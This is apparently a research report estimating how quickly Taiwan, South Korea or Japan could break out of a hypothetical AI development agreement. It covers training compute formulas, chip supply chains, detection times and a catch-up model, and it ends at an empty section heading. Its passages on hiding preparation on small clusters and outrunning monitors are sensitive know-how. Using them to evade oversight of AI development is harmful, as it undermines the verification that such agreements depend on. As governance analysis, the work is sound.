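# AI breakout capacity of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as chip-producing states

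## What AI breakout means and what it requires

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make most of the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI). Taiwanese factories produce most of the world's advanced logic chips, and Korean factories produce most of the fast memory used alongside them. Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines needed to make both. Yet none of the three has a company that trains frontier models, meaning models about as capable as the best in existence at a given date. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from a nonprofit research institute, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, probably had the most computing power of any AI developers at the end of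 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

This division of labour would matter if states ever agreed to limit AI development. Breakout means withdrawing from such an agreement, or secretly violating it, and training a model that it forbids. Each party would want to know how quickly another could do this. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the forbidden model exists. A state's breakout capacity consists of the things that determine its breakout time: chips, electricity, people and freedom of action. A state with chip factories seems well placed to obtain chips but may still lack most of the rest.

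### From uranium to chips

The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers was designed to lengthen that time to a set target. US officials estimated Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The deal cut Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium enough to raise this, by the negotiators' estimate, to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. Breakout time does not include the time needed to build a usable warhead.

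The time needed to train an AI model can be estimated in the same way as the time needed to enrich uranium. Enrichment takes a certain amount of separation work, and dividing that amount by the rate at which the centrifuges do the work gives the time. Training takes a certain number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which are performed at a certain rate by AI accelerators, chip packages built for AI calculation such as Nvidia's GPUs. The accelerators therefore correspond to the centrifuges, and Taiwan looks like a state that builds centrifuges for nearly everybody while running relatively few at home.

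The comparison with nuclear breakout is misleading in other respects. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a cluster of accelerators can train one model after another and serve ordinary customers in between, so owning one is not a sign of bad intent. Accelerators also age quickly. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed stockpile's share of the world total falls to less than a third of its original level within a year.

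Better algorithms keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given level of AI capability, whereas the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the FLOP needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ a year from now at the slowest rate, and less than 10²⁵ at the fastest. Given this range, a breakout time calculated when an agreement is signed could be badly wrong a year later. This is one reason the regime Barnett describes would restrict research into better methods, as well as cap training runs and track chip production.

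Chips are only one of several inputs to AI breakout. A state with a warehouse full of accelerators still needs electricity to run them, data, and people who have run very large training jobs before. In a bomb programme, by contrast, fissile material was the hard part, so it made sense to measure little else.

### Matching the frontier or passing it

Breakout time means little without a stated target. One possible target is the frontier at the time the agreement froze it. A state aiming for it knows that such a model can be built and roughly what resources that took. Its researchers can read published work, study how the leading models behave and train on their outputs, or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further. Better hardware also makes the target easier to reach. GPT-4, the leading model in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to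 train by Epoch AI's estimate. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single data centre could have done more than 20 runs of that size every month.

Passing the frozen frontier differs from matching it because no existing model shows which ideas work. The state has to find out for itself, which takes experiments, researchers and probably some expensive mistakes. Success would give it capabilities that nobody else has, whereas matching the frontier brings parity with rivals who already have such models.

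### The stages of a breakout

A breakout programme has to obtain chips, install and power them, prepare data and methods, train the model, and repeat whatever fails.

Chips for a breakout can come from the stock of finished accelerators already in the country or from the flow of new ones from its factories. The stock is available on the first day and inspectors can count it, while the flow takes time to build up and depends on the factories continuing to run and receive imports. But when the industry is growing this fast, the flow is large relative to the stock. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the capacity at the end of that year is less than a year old. This is the main reason to think that chip production might matter for breakout.

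Chips can be installed quickly if a building and a grid connection are ready. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. Epoch AI notes that by late 2025 the company was describing this gap in weeks. To estimate developers' computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips starting to run. A state without spare buildings or power would take longer.

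Much of this work can overlap. Engineers can install chips as they arrive. Training can start on part of a cluster, and Epoch AI believes developers can add newly acquired chips during a run, with engineering effort. Preparation can continue alongside both. A patient state would do most of it before deciding to break out, using experiments small enough to stay within the limits.

A developer can't repeat a training run until it learns that the run went wrong, and sometimes it learns this late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 and put it on sale. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. OpenAI could withstand that setback, but a state with a single cluster and rivals about to respond might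 not get a second attempt.

If training waits for the full cluster, the stages combine roughly like this:

breakout time = max(chips + installation, preparation) + T × (1 + k)

Here T is the length of the training run and k is the share of it that has to be repeated. Suppose chips and installation together take three months, preparation takes six, the run takes almost five, and half the run has to be repeated. The total is then about 13 months, or about 10 if the state had finished preparing before it made the decision.

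### How long the training takes

The length of the run follows from a simple formula:

T = C / (N × p × u)

C is the FLOP the model needs, N the number of accelerators, p the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, and u the share of that peak the run achieves. Accelerators differ in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run achieves 40% of it, 100,000 H100-equivalents deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, to train. To finish in 90 days, the state would need about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

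Two of these inputs are questionable. The speed of 10¹⁵ may be too low, since it is close to an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalents by the 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high, so a developer able to train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would need about half the time. The 40% utilisation is generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training at two Chinese companies, on chips with slower memory and connections than the H100. They assumed much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward and spends much of its time generating answers. At 30% utilisation, training would take 193 days instead of 145, and at 20% it would take 289. An inexperienced team should probably expect a time in that range.

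Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. This estimate concerns commercial returns, and a government might accept a slower run, although that would give its rivals more time.

The formula treats N as fixed, which suits a stock of accelerators. In a flow, accelerators that arrive earlier contribute more computation because they run for longer. At the speed and use assumed above, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 475,000 accelerator-months. Suppose a state starts with none and adds 50,000 H100-equivalents every month, each joining the run on arrival. After t months it has accumulated 25,000 × t² accelerator-months, so it finishes in about 4.4 months, slightly sooner than with a fixed stock of 100,000. With both that stock and that flow, it finishes in about 2.8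 months. These figures are invented and leave out installation time, but they show how much a steady supply of new chips could shorten the run for a state able to keep that supply.

### How large a frontier training run is

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Any reference value for 2026 therefore relies on indirect evidence, and that evidence conflicts.

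A low value comes from Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that in December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same statement, adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. The figure includes the later phases of training, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. So 10²⁶ is a reasonable figure for a strong 2026 model, though perhaps not for the very strongest.

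For the middle value, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The high value has to be estimated from hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview quoted by PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Brockman's figure must be the right one, because the 100,000 server racks mentioned in the article itself would, at 72 GPUs per rack, hold close to all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the GPUs were Nvidia GB200 chips, each worth 2.53 H100-equivalents, a run of 100 days (a guess) at 40% utilization would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.7 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a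 year, and a year of such growth from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A high value of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is consistent with both the 8-bit estimate and this check.

| Reference value | C in FLOP | Basis | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 × 10²⁶ | Ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 29 days | 32,000 |
| Middle | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 145 days | 160,000 |
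| High | 2 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra's hardware; growth trend | 580 days | 640,000 |

The times all assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025. Reaching the low value in three months would take 2% of that capacity, and reaching the high value would take more than a third.

If the low value is right, breakout is much easier than most proposals for agreements assume, and backslashN concluded that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough for it, or may soon be. This worry seems sound for a state that has Anthropic's methods, but it is weaker for one that lacks them. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A newcomer with ordinary methods might spend several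 times as much and get a worse model.

C covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that produce good methods. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Spending on experiments can rise even when the final run gets smaller. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

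Companies pay for computing largely by the chip-hour, so these shares of spending are also roughly shares of chip time. At MiniMax's ratio, a 145-day final run would come with about 500 days of other work on the same 100,000 chips. At OpenAI's ratio, it would come with more than 1,300 days. These figures surely overstate what one breakout model needs, because the totals include several models and research meant for later ones. A state that only wants to match the frontier should also be able to skip experiments that others have already done. But the evidence for such savings is thin. MiniMax, a follower, has a much lower ratio than OpenAI, but Z.ai is also a follower and its ratio is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

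### Detection and the time left to respond

Whether a breakout succeeds depends on the detection time, which runs from the start of the breakout until other parties know of it, and on how long they then take to act. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which Barnett says makes monitoring easier. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might also struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. Early preparation on small clusters would be much harder to detect. Late detection is also harder to remedy than in the nuclear case, because a model that took 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few, and other states may have no way to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy.

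The economist Li Gan has modelled this contest between breakout and response. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader and a follower both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and fades as the follower draws near. If own research runs at a constant speed, the time to catch a halted leader is

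catch-up time = ln(1 + r) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and r is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. With r at about 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months, twice its original lag. Gan's full version, in which research speeds up as computing power and capability grow, starts from the same six-month lag and the same 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. Give the follower the leader's computing power and no diffusion at all, and it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

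The leader can restart while still ahead only if detection and response together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. This catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if neither side improves its models, because computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, close to the seven months Emberson measured worldwide. At Gan's rate, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of pause and to 5.7 after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a breakout would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later it would detect the breakout only after the follower had overtaken the leader. If two countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and the important question is how large a lead must be to be decisive.

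Gan presents these numbers as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up are judgments borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs that determine whether cooperation lasts. The model has only two powers, each already running an advanced AI programme. Computing power grows at a set rate, and there is no third country that makes the chips and could withhold them or keep them for itself. If that growth stopped, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking, so chip producers could strongly influence how long such a pause holds. The 4.4 months is not an estimate of breakout time for Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, because Gan's follower starts with a working laboratory six months behind the frontier.

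## How an AI chip is made and which steps each state performs

Nvidia's B300 accelerator is a good example of how an AI chip is made, because it uses the type of memory that still made up most AI-chip memory sales in mid-2026. It has two logic dies at its centre, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and supply data fast enough to keep them running. Advanced packaging joins these ten pieces into one component, and server makers then fit 72 of these into a rack. Nvidia designs the B300 in the United States but owns no chip factories, so other companies do nearly all of the physical work, most of it in East Asia.

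### Design, materials and machines

Designing a chip like this takes a large team several years and requires specialised software. Three firms held 74% of the market for this software in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is the largely US-based arm of a German company.

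The finished design is a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. It goes to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC turns the patterns into masks, which are stencils for printing the layers. Engineers fit a design to one foundry's process, so Nvidia couldn't simply send the same files to Samsung.

Specialist firms grow large silicon crystals, slice them into discs 30 centimetres wide (wafers) and polish them. Five firms had 90% of this market in 2025, according to Akimitsu. The five usually named are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, SK Siltron in South Korea and Siltronic in Germany, so each of the three states has at least one large supplier.

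To print a layer, a machine first coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A scanner then shines light onto it in the pattern of the mask. Other machines wash away part of the resist, etch the exposed areas, add new material and clean the surface, and the process repeats for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. Five firms had 70% of the market for chipmaking machines of all kinds in 2025, according to Akimitsu's figures. Three are American, and the other two are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

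Even countries with many chip factories import most of their chipmaking equipment. According to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026), South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment were 68% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and its imports of lithography machines were 286% higher.

Japan contributes mainly at this stage. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of US chip diplomacy, names Japan as the leader in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery but attaches no numbers. Few of the Japanese shares in circulation carry a recent date. Estimates from the early 2020s usually look like this:

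- Photoresists: about 90% for Japanese firms together, and probably more for the EUV kind.
- Silicon wafers: about half, nearly all of it Shin-Etsu and SUMCO.
- Insulating film for the boards under large processors: nearly all, from a single company, Ajinomoto.
- Coating and developing machines: about 90%, from Tokyo Electron.
- Wafer-cleaning machines: more than half, mostly from SCREEN and Tokyo Electron.
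- Inspection machines: the only supplier of machines that check EUV masks with EUV light was Lasertec, although the American company KLA led in inspecting the wafers themselves.

Such shares tend to move slowly because a chipmaker that changes its resist or cleaning machines has to retest its whole process. The figures are probably still roughly right in 2026, but they are too old for a precise calculation.

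### Logic dies

TSMC makes the B300's dies on a process it sells as 4 nm, a variant of its 5 nm generation. The number no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip, but smaller numbers mean newer processes. A wafer takes about three or four months to make, because it passes through about 80 printed layers that take a day or a day and a half each. Each finished wafer yields dozens of usable dies. Epoch AI estimates that a 4 nm wafer sells for about $18,500 and that TSMC produced 576,000 wafers from the 5 nm generation and 400,000 from the newer 3 nm generation in the last quarter of 2025.

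Taiwan's share of the world's advanced logic production depends on what counts as advanced. A very common figure is 92%, which Akimitsu lists among market data for 2025, but the report cited for it dates from 2021, before TSMC had made any chips in Arizona. The market research firm TrendForce uses a much broader definition, all foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and newer, although a 16 nm process is far too old to make a B300. On that basis, TrendForce News' *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives Taiwan 66%, South Korea 11%, the United States 10% and China 9%. For 2023, TrendForce gave Taiwan 68% on the broad definition and, as quoted by Semiconductor Digest, nearly 80% on a narrower one.

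Company shares differ from national shares because they include plants abroad. TSMC took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue across all process generations in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. For 5 nm and newer processes, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity, with a range of 85% to 95%. *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) argues that the usual figures understate TSMC's position at the leading edge because people define "advanced" inconsistently.

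Epoch AI's numbers imply that TSMC made about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm in late 2025, out of about 362,000 worldwide. TSMC's only plant making these wafers outside Taiwan was in Arizona, and it was originally planned for 20,000 a month. If it ran at that rate, Taiwan made about 84% of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers, or between 80% and 89% across Epoch AI's range. Arizona's output has probably grown since, so Taiwan's 2026 share may be slightly lower.

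| What the share covers | Share | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, all foundry revenue | 72.5% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| TSMC, capacity at 5 nm and newer | About 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Plants in Taiwan, output at 3 and 5 nm | About 84% | Late 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's figures |
| Plants in Taiwan, foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and newer | 66% | 2024 | TrendForce |

Taiwan's share is falling, though more slowly than TrendForce once expected. In May 2024 the firm forecast that, on the broad definition, the share would drop to 55% by 2027. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the firm was forecasting 55% for 2030.

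Companies outside Taiwan also make chips at the newest level. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before TSMC's first. But TSMC caught up quickly, earning 8% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm chips in the third quarter, according to 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026).

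### High-bandwidth memory

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker drills thousands of tiny vertical channels through each memory chip, fills them with metal and grinds the chip thin. It then stacks the chips and bonds them on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of twelve memory chips each. By common industry estimates, turning a blank wafer into a finished stack takes around six months, longer than making the logic dies that use the memory.

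Only three companies make HBM in volume. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they are weaker evidence than company accounts. In November, Counterpoint still expected Samsung to become the largest supplier only in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

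Whether SK Hynix or Samsung ranks first matters little for South Korea as a state. Together they had 83% of the market in the second quarter, and the Swiss bank UBS expects them to ship 80% of all HBM, measured by storage capacity, in 2027. Both companies produce HBM in Korea, which is why Bernstein could use export data. Samsung finishes its HBM in South Chungcheong province, and SK Hynix works in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi.

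Nvidia's coming Rubin accelerators use HBM4, the next generation of HBM. HBM4 ties memory more closely to advanced logic because its base die is a fairly sophisticated logic chip. Samsung makes this die on its own 4 nm line (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, so half of Korea's HBM industry will need a Taiwanese part to finish its newest product.

### Packaging, testing and racks

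TSMC calls its main advanced packaging process CoWoS. Workers first test the logic wafers and cut them into dies, which takes one to four weeks. Machines then place the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with much denser wiring than any circuit board could hold. This assembly goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that links it to the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. Packaging mistakes are expensive because a failed package can ruin good dies and memory.

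TSMC, whose plants for this work are in Taiwan, did about 90% of it in 2025, according to Akimitsu. The Taiwanese company ASE does some of the rest. Ordinary packaging is much more widely spread, mainly across China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico, according to Elcano Royal Institute. The plants in those countries mostly lack the equipment to package an accelerator. But firms from Taiwan and China still have over 70% of the wider market for outsourced packaging and testing, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), written for the research firm IDC.

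Japan and Taiwan supply most of the substrates, and the Japanese company Ibiden is an especially prominent supplier of those for AI chips. Much of the testing also happens in Taiwan, often on machines from Japan's Advantest.

Turning a new logic wafer into a saleable accelerator takes roughly five to seven months in total. An already finished wafer needs about 10 weeks, and Epoch AI gives a range of 8 to 14. Epoch AI uses about 16 weeks in a separate calculation, which would be consistent if that figure includes part of the time in the factory. If the memory also has to start from blank wafers, the whole process takes about eight months.

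In the last step, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the accelerators into racks with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and liquid cooling, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. This takes weeks if every part is available.

### The scarcest component

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The remaining logic capacity was mostly used to make chips for phones, personal computers and networks. An AI company short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, whereas producing more HBM or packaging required new production lines.

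The shortage has moved from one component to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce forecast that capacity will reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would cut the shortfall from about 20% of demand to about 10%.

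HBM is the scarcest component in 2026. All three makers have sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV scanners. The four designers' component costs rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost.

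Part of this scarcity arises because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for much of the same factory capacity, and ordinary DRAM has become extremely profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier, while revenue from DDR, the standard type for servers and PCs, grew by 500%, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网. When SK Hynix had trouble getting HBM4 through a customer's tests, it switched some lines to ordinary memory, TrendForce reported. Such lines can presumably switch back, so Korea could probably make more HBM fairly soon by making less of other memory. Otherwise, it would mostly have to wait for new factories, and the main ones don't start producing until 2028.

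Logic dies may be the next component to run short. TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines were already full in the second quarter of 2026. With Rubin, Nvidia's largest product moves from the 5 nm generation to 3 nm, where Apple and others are also big customers.

Epoch AI's data leave out Chinese designers such as Huawei and everything in the rack other than the accelerators, and the quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The contrast between 90% and 12% is too large for these limitations to explain.

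The number of accelerators that come out of all this is set by whichever component runs out first. For the B300:

accelerators = min(logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

Suppose a state has 200,000 good logic dies, 240,000 HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity for 80,000 accelerators. The dies are enough for 100,000 accelerators, but the HBM is enough for only 30,000, so the state finishes 30,000 and has 140,000 dies left over. Doubling its supply of dies would not increase its output. Without HBM it could not finish any accelerators, however many logic dies it made.

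The amounts needed for a breakout are nevertheless small by the industry's standards. A training run the size of Grok 4's, finished in 90 days, takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents. This equals 64,000 B300s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, which contain 128,000 logic dies and 512,000 HBM stacks. If a wafer yields 40 good dies, the logic dies require 3,200 wafers, less than 2% of what TSMC made in one month from its 5 nm generation in late 2025. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, although these were older and smaller types. A state could therefore build a serious cluster with a modest supply of the three components, but it would need all of them, even if it dominated the production of one.

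### Where the plants are and who owns them

Market shares usually reflect who owns the plants, but a government that needed chips quickly would care more about which plants are on its territory. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts factories by location. In September 2025 it found that monthly capacity for logic chips under 20 nm was 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These figures are converted to the equivalent number of smaller 20-centimetre wafers. Japan was not among the top five. The US figure includes Intel's factories and the US plants of Taiwanese and Korean companies.

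TSMC's Arizona plant makes 4 nm chips, including dies for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to which the B300 belongs. In October 2025, the two companies presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, which still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's operating plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, makes 12 nm and older chips for products such as cars and cameras, which are not useful for building a modern accelerator. Samsung's most advanced foreign plant is in Taylor, Texas, and the South Korean government would not have direct access to its output in a crisis.

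Micron is American, but it makes much of its DRAM in Hiroshima and in Taichung, in central Taiwan, where it also packages and tests HBM. Taiwan therefore has HBM production within its borders, although no Taiwanese company makes HBM in volume. The OECD lists Micron among the five largest operators of chip factories in Japan. *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), a list of chip plants and planned expansions, gives expected start dates of 2027 for another Micron site in Taiwan, formerly PSMC's, and the second half of 2028 for a $10 billion Micron expansion in Japan.

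A state can't easily replace a missing plant by converting another one. In the OECD's data, 96% of the 48 factories that can make logic chips under 20 nm make nothing else, and more than 88% of the 79 that can make ordinary memory make only that. Almost 80% of South Korea's wafer capacity is in the process range used mainly for memory. This is the world's largest concentration of memory production, but it can't produce logic dies, so Korea's domestic supply of logic dies depends on Samsung's much smaller foundry lines.

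In the table below, "yes" means that plants in the country already perform the step at about the level a B300 requires, even if they import their machines and materials. "Partly" means that they produce small volumes, work at a lower technical level or do only some of the work. Taiwan can complete every step from logic dies to racks if it can use Micron's memory plants. South Korea can perform the same steps but has much less capacity for advanced packaging and rack assembly. Japan's gaps are in the middle steps of production, where the Japanese company Rapidus is only now trying to establish 2 nm production, and its strengths are in the supplies that the other two import.

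| Step | Who does it for the B300 | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, United States | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Design software | US firms and Siemens | No | No | No |
| Silicon wafers | Mostly Japanese firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV photoresists | Mostly Japanese firms | No | Partly | Yes |
| EUV scanners | ASML, Netherlands | No | No | No |
| Coating and cleaning machines | Mostly Japanese firms | Partly | Partly | Yes |
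| Logic dies, 5 nm or newer | TSMC, Taiwan and Arizona | Yes | Yes, Samsung | Trial production only |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, in US-owned plants | Yes | Partly, in a US-owned plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Yes | Partly | Trial production only |
| Package substrates | Mostly Japanese and Taiwanese firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Mostly in Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
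| Server and rack assembly | Taiwanese firms, in several countries | Yes | Partly | Partly |

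## AI chips, data centres and electricity inside each state

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together probably hold no more than about 2% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the accelerators that Taiwanese plants package go to American data centres. A government that decided to break out would have to start with the chips already on its territory, which are few and scattered across many owners. Electricity is a smaller obstacle, since each grid could power a large training run, though only at certain locations.

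### How customs records show where chips go

The best evidence on the location of AI chips is Epoch AI's chip imports database, launched in October 2026 and updated in November, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that this method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Taiwan's trade records capture most of them as they leave.

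For a country that imports its accelerators, the basic calculation is:

computing power kept = (AI hardware imports − re-exports) ÷ price per H100-equivalent

A country that imports $5 billion of AI servers in a year, re-exports $1 billion of them and pays $20,000 per H100-equivalent would add 200,000 H100-equivalents. These numbers are invented, but the price is roughly right for recent Nvidia servers. The price per H100-equivalent matters because the same money buys much less computing power in some chips than in others. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

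Customs records are hard to compare because countries classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that the United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other in July 2025 under three codes for AI-related products. The United States put most of it under the code for servers, while Taiwan put more under the codes for graphics cards and parts. An analyst who counted only servers would get very different totals from the two sets of records. Adding the three codes together mostly solves this, but it includes goods that have little to do with AI. South Korea exports large quantities of ordinary memory modules, which fall under the code for parts, so subtracting its exports from its imports could badly understate the accelerators it keeps.

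Two countries' trade records may also differ on whether a shipment took place. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Records that miss the final shipment into China count the smuggled chips in the transit country instead.

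The method is least reliable for Taiwan, whose own stock is the small difference between very large production and nearly equal exports. If Taiwanese plants package 25 million H100-equivalents in a year, which is plausible for 2026, a 1% error in the export figures would change the estimate of Taiwan's stock by about 250,000 H100-equivalents, probably more than the whole stock. Some of the accelerators still in Taiwan are also finished goods awaiting shipment to foreign customers. Japan is the easiest of the three to measure because it imports nearly all of its accelerators and re-exports few.

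### How much computing power each state has

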